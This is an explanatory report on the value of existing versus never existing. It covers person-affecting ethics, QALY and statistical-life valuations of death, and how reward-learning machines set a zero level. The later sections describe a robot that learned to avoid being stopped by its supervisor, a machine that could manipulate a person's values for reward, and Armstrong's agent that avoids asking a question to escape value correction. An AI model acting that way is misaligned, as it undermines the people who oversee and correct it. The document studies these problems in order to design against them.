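Broome reports an earlier, simpler suggestion by Rabinowicz that one history of the world is better for a person than another if she prefers it. She can prefer a history that does not include her, so this also allows a comparison with N. But it would imply that N is better for the adolescent who briefly wishes he had never been born. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call the suggestion unsatisfactory as it stands.

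The phrase "for her sake" raises a more serious difficulty with the angel. If it means "out of concern for what is better for her", we have explained "better for" in terms of itself. If it means something else, people might want things for a person's sake that are not good for her. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give the example of feeling sorrow at other people's suffering. This may make someone a better person, and we might want it for her sake, but it isn't clear that it makes her better off. They suggest that the circular version may be preferable, because a circular account can still show how concepts are connected.

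That is true, but the circularity is a bigger problem for comparing L with N than for comparing L with D. We can compare L with D by adding up Ana's years, whatever "for her sake" means. But if we are unsure whether L is better for her than N, knowing that her angel would prefer whatever is better for her doesn't help us decide.

Our firm opinions about some cases do help, because we hold them before we have any theory of sakes. Someone who cared about a person would surely rather she never lived than lived in constant agony. It is less clear that anyone would want a happy child to exist *for that child's sake*, as opposed to the parents' or the world's. So the angel example seems to support Nebel's asymmetry at least as well as it supports the view of Arrhenius and Rabinowicz.

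Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve raise a further problem. Suppose a couple could have a child whose life would be awful. While they are deciding, the child's angel ought to prefer that he never exist, so never existing is better for him. If they decide against having him, he will never exist, and on Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's view, never existing is then no longer better for him. The couple's reason for not creating him would stop being true because they acted on it, which is strange.

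Arrhenius and Rabinowicz could reply that if the child was never going to exist, never existing was not better for him beforehand either. To decide, the couple seem to need to know only that if they have him, his life will be worse for him than no life. But Arrhenius and Rabinowicz would then have to give up the formula that whatever the angel ought to prefer is better for the person she looks after.

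An angel who cares only about welfare may also disagree with the person she protects. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve imagine a man whose life has been mostly struggle and pain. A neighbour tells him his well-being is so low that his life is not worth living, and he is reasonably insulted. He has treated others well and pursued noble aims, and he thinks his existence has great value even though he would have liked an easier life. If his total well-being is −20, the angel would have preferred that he never exist. Letting his own view decide avoids the insult, but this is possible only because he was born.

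### Better for someone

The existential question matters beyond individual lives because of the *person-affecting restriction*, the principle that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Part of its appeal comes from cases of levelling down. Making the happiest people in a country miserable while helping nobody would reduce inequality, but it seems that this could not make things better overall, since it would be better for no one.

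In what Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call the Future Bliss or Hell Case, we choose who will live after us. Put numbers on it, with 1,000 people alive today whose welfare is the same either way:

- In Bliss, 1,000 future people have a lifetime welfare of 350 each.
- In Hell, 1,000 different people have −350 each.

Bliss is obviously better than Hell. But suppose that existing can't be better or worse for anyone than never existing. Then Bliss is not better for its inhabitants, and Hell is not worse for its inhabitants, since each group would otherwise never exist. Present people don't care either way. Bliss is therefore better for no one, so according to the restriction it is not better than Hell.

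We have to give up either the restriction or the ban on comparisons. If existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing, Bliss is better for the people who would live in it, and this solves the problem. Nebel's view may help less than it seems. It implies that Hell is worse for its inhabitants, but they never exist if we choose Bliss, so we still need to know whether an outcome can be better for people who are never born.

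Arrhenius and Rabinowicz address that question. In one future, only the present 1,000 people exist. In a second, there are also the 1,000 people in Hell. If the first comes about, the miserable people never exist, so on their view it is better for nobody. The restriction would then imply that avoiding Hell was no improvement. They therefore adopt Nils Holtug's wider version, which also counts anyone who would exist if either outcome came about. If the second future had come about, the people in Hell would have existed, and the first would have been better for them.

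*Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* (Pummer 2024) explores the view that what we have reason to do depends wholly on what could be said for or against an act from the points of view of particular individuals. Anyone who holds a view of this kind has to decide whether people who will exist only if we act have a point of view that counts before we act.

Even the wider restriction excludes some well-known theories. Suppose we add 1,000 people with welfare of 50 each to a population of 1,000 people at 350. The average falls from 350 to 200, so the outcome is worse on a theory that ranks populations by average welfare. It is also worse on Broome's theory if the critical level is 100, because each newcomer is 50 below it. Yet nobody is worse off, and the newcomers have lives worth living. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz take this to show that the restriction is substantive. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve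 think the restriction is too strong because it excludes Broome's view, which they consider reasonable.

### The route to the Repugnant Conclusion

The *Repugnant Conclusion* is Parfit's name for the claim that for any population of people with excellent lives, there is a better one in which everyone's life is barely worth living. It follows directly from judging populations by their total welfare, since enough tiny amounts add up to more than any large one. But if existing can be better for people than never existing, we can also reach it without adding anyone's welfare to anyone else's. Consider three populations:

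| Population | The first 1,000 people | Another 1,000,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 350 each | Never exist |
| Mixed | 351 each | 1 each |
| Vast | 2 each | 2 each |

The argument has three steps:

1. Mixed is better than Small for the first thousand, who each gain 1. It is also better for the other million, if a life just worth living is better for them than none. An outcome that is better for everyone who would exist in either is better overall, so Mixed is better than Small.
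2. Vast contains the same people as Mixed. Its average is higher, at 2 instead of about 1.35, and everyone is equally well off. So Vast is at least as good as Mixed, for anyone who dislikes inequality even slightly.
3. So Vast is better than Small, although everyone in it has a life that is barely worth living.

The existential question matters in the first step. If we can't compare the million lives with never existing, or if, as Nebel thinks, good lives are incommensurable with never existing, then Mixed is not better for the million and the argument fails there. This doesn't rule out the Repugnant Conclusion, because someone who judges populations by total welfare will accept it anyway.

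In Roussos and Bowman's *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2021), Arrhenius considers a democracy in which a guardian angel votes on behalf of each possible future person, and the weight of each vote equals what that person has at stake. If a person would exist in only one of two outcomes, her stake is her welfare in that outcome. Suppose the choice is between 1,000 people with a welfare of 350 each and a million different people with a welfare of 2 each. The angels of the 1,000 have a combined weight of 350,000 and those of the million have 2,000,000, so the outcome with a million people wins. This kind of vote always ranks outcomes by total welfare.

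If existing cannot be better or worse than never existing, these angels have nothing at stake. Only present people, and future people who will exist whichever option is chosen, then decide the outcome. In a choice between two entirely different future populations, these voters might have no reason to prefer happy people to miserable ones. Who gets to vote therefore depends on whether existing can be better or worse than never existing, much as the choice between Ana's death and her changed life depended on whether her later selves had delegates in the parliament.

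Arrhenius and Rabinowicz do not regard the Repugnant Conclusion as a refutation of their view. They say that one could treat the argument as a new reason to accept the conclusion, or become more suspicious of the principle that whatever is better for everyone is better. Greaves and Cusbert add that the conclusion is less repugnant if existing can be better for people than never existing, because choosing Small over Vast then denies a million people something better for them. But this won't reassure those who doubt that there is anyone we would be denying.

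Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that existing can be better for a person, but they doubt that creating someone matters as much as helping someone who already exists. Suppose Fiona and Georgina are both ill and there is treatment for only one of them. Fiona would have a lifetime welfare of 70 with it and Georgina 69, and either would have 0 without it. Fairness seems to require giving them equal chances. Now suppose neither exists and we can create only one of them, Fiona with a welfare of 70 or Georgina with 69. If existing is better for each of them by that amount, fairness would seem to require equal chances again. Yet hardly anyone would think we had treated Georgina unfairly by choosing to create Fiona. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that the benefit of coming into existence may have less moral force than other benefits, which would also weaken the first step from Small to Mixed. They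 say this difference needs an explanation, which they do not have.

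## How surveys and choices put a number on being dead

Researchers can ask living people to compare longer lives with shorter ones, though they can't interview people who never exist. Health researchers ask people how many years of life they would give up to be healthy. Economists look at how much people would pay for a slightly lower risk of dying. Governments use the results to decide which drugs to pay for and which roads to make safer.

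### Trading years for health

Many health services measure the benefit of a treatment in *quality-adjusted life years*, or QALYs. To calculate them, analysts multiply each year of life by a weight for the person's state of health. Full health has a weight of 1 and being dead has a weight of 0, so ten years at a weight of 0.7 count as 7 QALYs.

The weights often come from a *time trade-off*, which Hoogenboom and Lipman (2025) describe in *Loss aversion in EQ-5D-Y-3L*. An interviewer asks someone to imagine living for ten years in a particular state of health, such as severe pain, and then dying. The alternative is a life in full health that may be shorter. The interviewer first offers equal lengths, and then keeps halving the range in which the answer could lie until the respondent finds the two lives equally good, to within half a year. Suppose Ana would take 7.5 healthy years over ten years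 in pain, wouldn't take 6, and finds 7 exactly as good. If every year of a given quality counts the same, then:

*10 × weight = 7 × 1, so weight = 0.7*

This method fails if the state is so bad that Ana would rather die at once than spend ten years in it, because even zero healthy years would be better. The interviewer therefore asks first whether she would prefer the ten years or immediate death. If she chooses death, both the question and the arithmetic change. She now compares ten healthy years followed by ten years in the bad state with a shorter, entirely healthy life. If she finds four healthy years just as good as the twenty-year life, then:

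*10 × 1 + 10 × weight = 4 × 1, so weight = −0.6*

Ten years in the bad state cancel out six of the healthy years before them. The lowest weight this method can produce is −1, for someone who would give up all ten healthy years to avoid the bad years that follow.

An influential British study in the 1990s handled states worse than being dead differently. It compared immediate death with a ten-year life that included some time in the bad state and was otherwise healthy. As Sampson, Parkin and Devlin (2020) explain in *Drop Dead*, the shortest time a respondent could choose in the bad state was three months. If the respondent considered even that life no better than dying at once, three bad months cancelled out 117 healthy ones, which gives a weight of −117 ÷ 3 = −39. Averaging one such answer with 38 answers of 1 would still give a negative result. The researchers rescaled the negative answers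 so that the lowest was −1. Sampson and colleagues call this choice arbitrary, as they do a later English study's decision to treat an answer of −1 as "−1 or lower".

### The new British weights

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises on which treatments the health service in England should fund. Since 27 August 2026 it has used a new set of weights in its standard analyses for adults, as Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026) report in *EQ-5D population norms for England*. To produce the weights, Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults, 1,102 by video and 98 in person, as they describe in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*. The sample matched the UK population for age, sex, ethnicity and socioeconomic group.

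The EQ-5D-5L is a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each has five levels of severity, which makes 3,125 possible states of health. The study obtained direct answers about 102 of these and used a statistical model to estimate the rest.

Each participant valued ten health states. Under the study's protocol, *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L, a Generic Measure of Health-Related Quality of Life* (2023), they first practised on several examples, including needing a wheelchair. After the ten tasks, the interviewer showed them the ranking their answers implied, with states worse than dead in a different colour, and asked which answers they would reconsider. The researchers left those answers out of the analysis.

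The worst state, with extreme problems on all five questions, got a weight of −0.567. ISPOR's *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, a summary from the professional society for health economics, compares this with −0.594 on the British scale from the 1990s. But the earlier English study, based on 996 people, gave the same state a weight of −0.285. An independent review found problems with some of that study's interviews and its modelling, though Cheng and colleagues note that these findings are still contested. Depending on the study, a year in the worst state cancels out either more than half of a healthy year or less than a third of one.

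Few people are in states with negative weights. Cheng and colleagues applied the new weights to 7,169 adults who had described their health in a 2017 survey, and 1.2% scored below zero. The weights come from other people who imagined being in those states, and the survey asked the adults only to describe their health, so the result doesn't mean that 1.2% of adults would rather be dead.

### Whether zero is only a convention

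Sampson and colleagues trace the scale to a 1972 paper by George Torrance and others, which gave the healthy state a value of one and the dead state a value of zero "for convenience". They argue that any two states could fix the scale, as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. A dead person has no years of life to multiply by a weight, so she gets no QALYs whatever weight we give to being dead. Sampson and colleagues would stop asking about death in these surveys, partly for this reason and partly because people's answers depend on much besides health.

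Healthcare Economist's *Why are QALYs 0 when you are dead?* (2024) quotes a later version of the argument, in which negative weights are explained without mentioning death. A state has a weight of −0.1 if a year in it involves a loss of quality worth 1.1 healthy years. But this requires a way to value a healthy year, and the obvious way is to compare having the year with not having it, which means being dead.

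Bram Roudijk, Rogier Donders and Peep Stalmeier defend giving being dead a value of 0. According to a summary from the Dutch medical centre Radboudumc (2018), their main reason is that the QALY formula multiplies a weight by a length of time, so there has to be a state whose duration makes no difference, and only being dead is a candidate. A related argument uses the *zero-condition*, the subject of a paper by Miyamoto, Wakker and colleagues. This condition holds that all health states are equally good if they last for no time. Zero years in pain and zero years in full health both amount to dying now, so both are worth 0, and it seems to follow that being dead is too.

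Schneider (2020) replies in *Setting Dead at Zero?* that "zero years in pain, then death" and "being dead" describe the same thing, so no preference between them can tell us what being dead is worth. He also addresses a textbook argument that any number other than zero would have to be counted for every year that someone is dead, forever. He answers that the years after everyone has died are the same whichever treatment we choose, so they cancel out.

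To see what is conventional here and what isn't, suppose that a health service can afford only one of two treatments. The first raises the weight of someone's next ten years from 0.5 to 0.8. The second gives someone five extra years at a weight of 0.5. The table shows the gain from each on the usual scale and on one of the alternatives that Sampson and colleagues consider, which puts the worst EQ-5D-5L state at 0 instead.

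| Scale | Better health for ten years | Five extra years |
|---|---|---|
| Dead at 0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Worst state at 0, dead years also count as 0 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Worst state at 0, dead years count as 0.36 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

On the second scale, the life-extending treatment ranks first. That scale moves every state of health up relative to being dead, so being dead counts as exactly as bad as the worst state, although the people surveyed thought the worst state was worse than being dead. The third scale also converts the value of being dead, so the treatments return to their original order.

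Sampson and colleagues are right that scoring being dead as 0 is a convention, but people would consider some states better than being dead and others worse whatever number we used. If surveys stop asking about death, someone will have to find another way to decide how much extending a life matters compared with improving one.

Averaging people's answers raises a further problem. *What if 0 is not equal to 0?* accepts that being dead should be set at zero for each individual, but denies that zero means the same thing for different people. If Rachel dreads dying and Ross hardly minds it, the scale still gives both of them 0 for being dead and 1 for full health, as if the distance from 0 to 1 were the same for each of them.

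### The price of a small risk

Suppose someone would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year. Dividing the payment by the risk gives $1,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = $10 million. If 10,000 people would each pay this much, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this figure the *value of a statistical life*, because nobody knows in advance whose death would be prevented.

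The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 prices, up from $9.1 million for 2012. At that rate, removing a 1-in-10,000 risk of death is worth $1,420 per person.

But the person who would pay $1,000 has not agreed to die for $10 million. The figure is a rate of exchange between money and small risks, and the rate rises steeply as the risk grows. A formula from Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, shows why. They write the utility of a year of life, a measure of how good it is for the person living it, as:

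*u(c) = b + c^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ)*

Here *c* is what the person consumes in a year, *γ* (gamma) determines how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks, and *b* is a constant. Being dead has a utility of 0. In their simplest model, the utility of a life is the utility of one year multiplied by the person's life expectancy.

If *γ* is 2, the formula becomes *u(c) = b − 1/c*. Suppose that *c* = 1 stands for $50,000 a year, that Ana consumes this much, and that *b* is 6. Each year is then worth 6 − 1 = 5 to her, and the thirty years in L are worth 150. At her current consumption, a little extra money adds utility at a rate of 1 unit per $50,000. Converted at this rate, her thirty years are worth 150 × $50,000 = $7.5 million.

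Now suppose that someone offers Ana money to accept a risk *p* of dying tonight. If she survives, she can spread the money evenly over her thirty years. The smallest offer she would accept raises her yearly consumption to the level *c′* at which:

*(1 − p) × 30 × u(c′) = 150*

| Risk of dying tonight | Payment at a flat $7.5 million per life | Payment Ana would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $750 | About $750 |
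| 1% | $75,000 | About $80,000 |
| 10% | $750,000 | About $1.9 million |
| 16% | $1.2 million | About $30 million |
| 1 in 6 | $1.25 million | No sum is enough |

However rich Ana becomes, a year can't be worth more than 6 to her, so thirty years can't be worth more than 180. A five-in-six chance of 180 is worth only 150, which she already has. If death is certain, the money adds nothing.

The model leaves out anything Ana might want the money to do for others. The father in Overvold's example did accept certain death for a sum, the insurance money that would pay for his sons' college. The comparison also fails when Ana is paying to avoid certain death. She might give everything she owns, but that would probably come to much less than $7.5 million.

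### The constant that sets life against death

In 1988 the economist Sherwin Rosen pointed out that in models of this kind, adding a constant to someone's utility can change her choices, and Hall and Jones build on this. Such a constant usually makes no difference, because it raises every option equally. But if we multiply yearly utility by the length of a life, a longer life includes the constant more times. The table compares two people who differ only in *b*.

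| | *b* = 6 | *b* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One year at $50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| One year at $100,000 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Gain from the extra $50,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Thirty years at $50,000 | 150 | 60 |
| Twenty-five years at $100,000 | 137.5 | 62.5 |
| Value of a year of life, when living on $50,000 | $250,000 | $100,000 |

If the length of their lives is fixed, these two people will make the same choices about how much to save or which financial gambles to take. But if both were offered twice as much to spend in return for five fewer years of life, the first would refuse and the second would accept. To estimate *b*, we therefore need to look at choices that affect how long people live or how likely they are to die.

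The constant also sets the *zero level*, the point at which living is neither good nor bad for the person. In this formula, that point is where *b* = 1/*c*, which is about $8,300 a year for the first person and $16,700 for the second. Without the constant, every year would have negative utility when *γ* is 2, so the formula would imply that even a rich person would be better off dead.

QALY weights work the same way. If we added 0.1 to the weight of every state of health and kept being dead at 0, relieving pain would bring the same benefit as before, but each extra year of life would count for 0.1 more. The value of an extra year depends on the distance between the weights for living and being dead. Jones uses a similar formula in a model where research usually makes someone richer but occasionally kills him. He notes that the utility of death could be any number and sets it to zero. Another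 number would give the same results if we shifted the utility of living by the same amount.

Hall and Jones use the constant to explain why Americans spend a growing share of their resources on health, from 5.2% in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000. As people get richer, another car or television adds less to a year, but another year is still worth having. If Ana's consumption doubled to $100,000, the utility of each year would rise slightly, from 5 to 5.5. But an extra dollar would be worth a quarter as much to her, so the value of a year in money would rise from $250,000 to $1.1 million. In their projections, the best share to spend on health is typically above 30% by the middle of this century.

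### What the answers measure

All of these figures come from people who were alive when they answered or chose, so they measure how living people regard being dead. No answers are missing because of the deaths being evaluated, whereas surveys of regret after surgery cannot include patients who died. The figures do not establish whether the dead have a welfare level of zero.

That attitude depends on the circumstances people imagine. *Does context matter?* surveyed 5,371 adults in Australia, Ireland and the UK, who compared states of health with immediate death. In Australia, respondents rated 15.5% of the states as worse than dead when given no background story, and 32.5% when they imagined being terminally ill, with three months to live and little support. Being dead would presumably be the same in both cases, so the change must come from how people saw the time they had left.

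In Ireland, *Euthanasia, religiosity and the valuation of health states* found that people's attitudes and beliefs can also significantly affect where they place being dead on the scale. Schneider mentions a participant in another study who thought being dead could score 100 out of 100 in heaven and 0 in hell. Some people may not notice how early the imagined death would come. Sampson and colleagues cite a study in which more than 40% of respondents didn't realize that a time trade-off with a ten-year timeframe implied a shorter life expectancy.

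The answers also reflect how much people dislike losing years they regard as theirs. Ana gave up three years when she accepted seven healthy years in place of ten in pain. If losing a year matters twice as much to her as gaining one, the correction that Hoogenboom and Lipman use lowers the weight for pain from 0.7 to 7 ÷ (7 + 2 × 3), or about 0.54. They interviewed 100 British adults to test whether this dislike of loss explains why adults usually give up fewer years on behalf of a ten-year-old than for themselves. When they corrected each person's answers, the gap between the answers for the child and those for the adult grew.

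A similar survey of Ana could use her original grid. If we put D at 0 and L at 1, as the health scale does with being dead and full health, then:

*weight of C = (rating of C − rating of D) ÷ (rating of L − rating of D)*

Ana's ratings tonight are 8 for L, −2 for C and −6 for D, which give C a weight of 4 ÷ 14, or about 0.29. If she goes on to live the life of prayer, her later ratings of 3 for L, 8 for C and −5 for D give C a weight of 13 ÷ 8, or about 1.63. An interviewer could ask for her view at either time, both of which come before D, and would record D as 0 each time.

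## What a machine that learns values should infer

Health researchers knowingly score being dead as 0, and they argue about whether they should. Machine learning has a similar zero, which can determine whether a machine tries to keep someone alive even if its designers never thought about death. A *value learner* is a machine that infers what people want from their choices, statements or ratings and acts on the inference. If Ana relied on one, it would need a way to rank D.

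### Fitting rewards to comparisons

Many value learners represent what a person wants with a *reward function*, which gives a number to each step of what happens. A step could be a move in a game or a year of a life. To learn the numbers, researchers show people pairs of short stretches of behaviour, called segments, and ask which they prefer. As Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, nearly all of this research assumes that the answers depend only on how much reward each segment contains. If the rewards in the two segments add up to S₁ and S₂, then:

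*chance of preferring the first segment = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(S₁ − S₂))*

The chance is 50% when the sums are equal. A lead of 1 raises it to 73%, and a lead of 3 to 95%. The machine adjusts its rewards to make the formula assign the highest possible probability to the answers people gave. Developers train chatbots this way in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare chatbot answers, the machine fits a reward function to the comparisons, and the chatbot learns to produce answers with high rewards.

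Suppose that both segments have *n* steps and we add a constant *c* to the reward for every step. Each sum rises by *nc*, so:

*(S₁ + nc) − (S₂ + nc) = S₁ − S₂*

The constant cancels, so the formula predicts the same answers as before. However many comparisons of this kind people make, the machine can't learn *c* from them.

Suppose Ana chooses a year among friends over a year alone 73% of the time. The machine could fit her choices equally well with rewards of 2 and 1 or with rewards of −1 and −2. It has to decide whether to give her a treatment that would let her live another thirty years among friends. Without it she dies tonight, and her future reward is 0. The machine would therefore treat her if it used the first pair of rewards, but let her die if it used the second.

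| Rewards that fit Ana's answers | Each year among friends | Thirty more years | Dying tonight | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 2 | 60 | 0 | Treats her |
| The same, shifted by −3 | −1 | −30 | 0 | Lets her die |

Ana told the machine which of two years she would rather have, but not whether either was better than no year at all, so her answers do not determine the zero level.

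Knox and colleagues give a less grim example, in which a machine receives a reward of −1 for each step it takes to reach a goal. If we shift the reward to +1 per step, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. The shift does no harm when every possible sequence of events has the same length, which may be partly why researchers so often fix the length of their tasks. In their experiments, the standard formula performed catastrophically on tasks that could end early unless they added a stopgap.

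When each segment has only one step, as in the best-known work on chatbots, the answers also don't determine how much the machine should discount the future. If it counted each year of Ana's life for 10% less than the year before, thirty years at 5 would total about 48 instead of 150.

### Technical regret

The standard formula ignores where a segment leaves someone. A car speeding towards a brick wall has lost no reward yet, while a car that swerves and scrapes the wall has lost some, so the formula favours the first car. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer the second. They propose that people compare segments by technical regret. If chance plays no part in what happens, it is:

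*regret = best total available at the start − (rewards in the segment + best total available at the end)*

The chance of preferring one segment to another then depends on how much less regret it has. Suppose that L, with its thirty years at 5 each, is the best future open to Ana. If she lives the first year of L, her regret is 150 − (5 + 145) = 0. If she dies tonight, it is 150 − (0 + 0) = 150, which is also what she loses on the deprivation account. Nobody has to feel this regret, so it doesn't matter that D's row is empty.

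Technical regret can also provide evidence about the zero level from comparisons in which nobody dies. Suppose Ana compares two equally pleasant years, but in one she takes up a habit that will shorten her life by ten years. The standard formula predicts that she will be indifferent between them. If her years are worth 5 each, the healthy year has a regret of 0 and the other has 150 − (5 + 95) = 50, so she should prefer the healthy one. If her years were worth −1 each, and these were her only options, the healthy year would have a regret of 10 and the harmful one 0. A preference for the healthy year therefore suggests that Ana's life is worth living to her.

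Knox and colleagues prove that if people judged by regret and compared every possible pair of segments often enough, a machine could work out which courses of action are best, meaning those with no regret. The standard formula doesn't guarantee this. The regret model and the standard formula agree when two segments start in the same place and both run to an ending, with no chance involved.

The researchers tested the idea on people recruited online, who watched a delivery van drive around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, and either ended the trip. After removing people who seemed not to understand the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. On a measure of prediction error where lower is better and guessing scores 0.69, the standard formula scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. This means the regret model typically gave people's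 actual choices a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the standard formula. Machines trained on the regret model also learned to drive well more often when there was little data, though machines trained on either model did well with plenty of data.

This is a modest improvement, and we can learn little from it about death, because the researchers told people in advance what each ending was worth. They also discarded the answers of anyone who preferred hitting a sheep. That makes sense when everyone knows a sheep costs $50, but a machine that did the same with people's views about dying would discard the answers that most need explaining.

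The regret model also assumes that people can recognise the best course of action. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes training people, and changing the questions they see, so that their answers fit whichever model the machine uses. This could make the answers easier to interpret, but someone trained to judge by regret has to take the value of an ending from the trainer or supply her own.

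### The zero after the end

Programmers typically represent the end of a task as a state that the machine never leaves, with a reward of 0 from then on, according to *Gymnasium* (2024), a paper about a standard software interface for this kind of training. The regret calculation for Ana used the same convention. People who write the other rewards by hand can choose them with this zero in mind, but the convention causes problems when the machine learns the other rewards and the zero stays fixed.

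Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found the problem in imitation learning, where a machine earns rewards for behaving like an expert. One common version gives only positive rewards, so the machine gains by carrying on, whatever it is doing, while another gives only negative rewards, so it gains by stopping early. In their simplest example, an expert takes two steps to reach a goal. With the positive rewards they use, the expert's route earns about 0.77, but an imitator that doubles back and repeats the first step before finishing earns about 1.06.

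They then removed the expert's demonstrations and gave a simulated hopping robot the same reward at every step. It still reached about a third of the expert's score. The rewards stopped when it fell, so learning to stay up was enough to score that well.

Their solution was to learn a reward for the finished state as well. A robot arm that had to reach for blocks failed completely without this change, even with 600 human demonstrations, but learned quickly with it. Later papers point out drawbacks. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes that it turns a task with an end into an endless one. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) warns that when a task can end in several ways, the machine may fail to distinguish finishing the job from stopping.

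That warning matters for human lives, since every complete record of a life ends in death. A machine that learned from such records would not classify being dead as unusual. To learn that Ana would rather not die at 50, it would have to consider when people die and what they do to avoid dying.

Even a reward of exactly 0 can strongly affect what a machine learns. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a human supervisor could stop a robot that was doing badly. The researchers attached no penalty to stops, but when a stop counted as the end of the task, the robot learned to avoid being stopped above all else and its success rate collapsed. A stop acted as a penalty because the robot lost all later rewards, just as death, on the deprivation account, is bad because the person loses the good things that later life would have held.

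The researchers fixed this by treating a stop as an interruption, so that the robot still got credit for what it could have earned afterwards. This works for a robot that can be restarted. But a machine that treated Ana's death as an interruption would go on crediting her with years she will never live, and so would count her death as no loss. Designers can't rely on learning to produce the right treatment. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the same of learned bonuses that guide a machine towards its goal, where someone has to impose the proper treatment of end states because learning doesn't guarantee it.

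### Reward functions that change

So far Ana has had one reward function, but her values change in C. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model a person whose reward function can be different at each step, partly because of what the machine does. They compare eight standards for judging the result. Three of them differ only in whose values score each step:

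- The *initial* standard uses the values the person had at the start.
- The *running* standard uses the values she has at that step. (They call it real-time reward.)
- The *final* standard uses the values she ends up with.

They illustrate the running standard with a machine that could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The first step is worth -100 by his present values, but every later step is worth +100 by his new values, so the machine converts him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

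Carroll and colleagues don't discuss outcomes that remove the person, so this report extends their standards by applying them to D. Suppose that Ana tonight would score each year of C at 1, and that the Ana who lives those years would score each at 6.

| Standard | Who scores each year | L | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Ana tonight | 150 | 30 | 30 × her score for a year without her |
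| Running | Ana in that year | 150 | 180 | No scores to add up |
| Final | Ana after thirty years | 150 | 180 | Nobody to score it |

The initial standard can handle D because tonight's Ana can have a view about a world without her. She might rate a year in that world 0, or −1 because her book stays unfinished. A rating of −1 would bring D to −30.

Under the running standard, a machine would probably give D a score of 0, because the sum of no numbers is 0. But this zero, like any other number that might fill D's row, contains no information about Ana. If she would score her later years at −1 each, the machine would rank D higher, even if she would much rather have those years than die.

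We could repair the final standard by using the preferences Ana has just before she dies. Carroll and colleagues worry that this standard lets a machine influence people without restriction, since it ignores what they thought earlier. Death makes this danger worse, because the machine only has to persuade Ana to favor D for one evening to get a good score for it, and she can't change her mind afterward.

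Another of their standards uses the values a person would have had if the machine had done nothing. If the machine is considering killing Ana, who would otherwise live, this fills the empty row with the values Ana has in L. But the standard fails if she will die unless the machine saves her, because doing nothing leaves no later Ana whose values could be used to score the years she would gain.

Carroll and colleagues also propose allowing a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. In Ana's original grid, every possible Ana ranks D last, so the machine may save her but may not kill her. The case of the adolescent who wants to shoot himself is harder, because his present self objects to a rescue that his later self would be grateful for, so the machine would have to stand by. Carroll and colleagues admit that the rule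 may be too restrictive, because it sometimes permits only inaction.

### Learners that steer their own lessons

A value learner usually acts while it is still learning, and it may have reasons to prefer learning some values over others. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) gives a deliberately silly example called "Cake or Death". A machine thinks it equally likely that the right goal is baking cakes or killing people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It could first ask which goal is right, but it already expects to hear "cake".

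- If it asks, it will value only cake and will bake one, for a score of 1.
- If it doesn't ask, it will go on giving each goal a weight of a half. It will cause three deaths, for a score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

So the machine doesn't ask. It can predict the answer, but its values don't change until someone tells it. If cakes had been the easier option, it would have had the opposite incentive and schemed to get the question answered.

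Armstrong shows that the motive disappears if the machine judges its future actions by its future values, and also meets a condition he calls "conservation of expected ethics":

*expected probability that a goal is right, after any action = its probability now*

The machine can still learn, because its probability for cake may go from a half to 0 or 1. But it can't choose an action that will predictably push the probability in one direction. The condition must also hold given any fact, since otherwise the machine might avoid a hint such as "the right goal is the harder one".

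This gives a precise reason not to count a dead person's silence as approval. Suppose a machine is 90% sure that Ana wants to go on living. If it lets her live and asks her in a year, it may end up more or less sure, but on average it should stay at 90%. Now suppose it treats a lack of complaints as evidence of satisfaction. Ana can't complain if she dies tonight, so the machine could predictably lower the 90% by letting her die. If it draws no conclusion from her silence, the figure stays at 90% and Armstrong's condition holds.

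Armstrong doesn't know how to build a machine that meets the condition in general. He instead proposes a machine that receives compensating reward whenever its values change, so that it neither seeks nor resists the change. He acknowledges that such a machine might have no motive to preserve the equipment that updates its values. If that equipment includes Ana, who answers its questions, the machine wouldn't kill her to avoid correction, but it also wouldn't protect her so that it could be corrected later.

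Choosing a better source of evidence may not be enough. Armstrong has argued elsewhere that what people say they want, what they regret and what an idealised version of them would want tend to agree in ordinary life, because people who regret something usually also complain about it and avoid it next time. He compares this to a town with only sunny days and snowstorms, where a thermometer and a barometer are almost interchangeable until the weather becomes more varied. An AI could take people into situations so unusual that the three no longer agree, and he thinks it would then be a mistake to ask which one to follow without a theory of what values are.

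Because people die, the situation need not be unusual. In Ana's case, her stated preference tonight puts D at −6 and her idealised adviser puts it at −7, but there is no later regret to measure. Two of the methods still agree, so this isn't the complete breakdown that Armstrong fears, but a machine that relied on regret would already lack the evidence it needs.

### Asking people later

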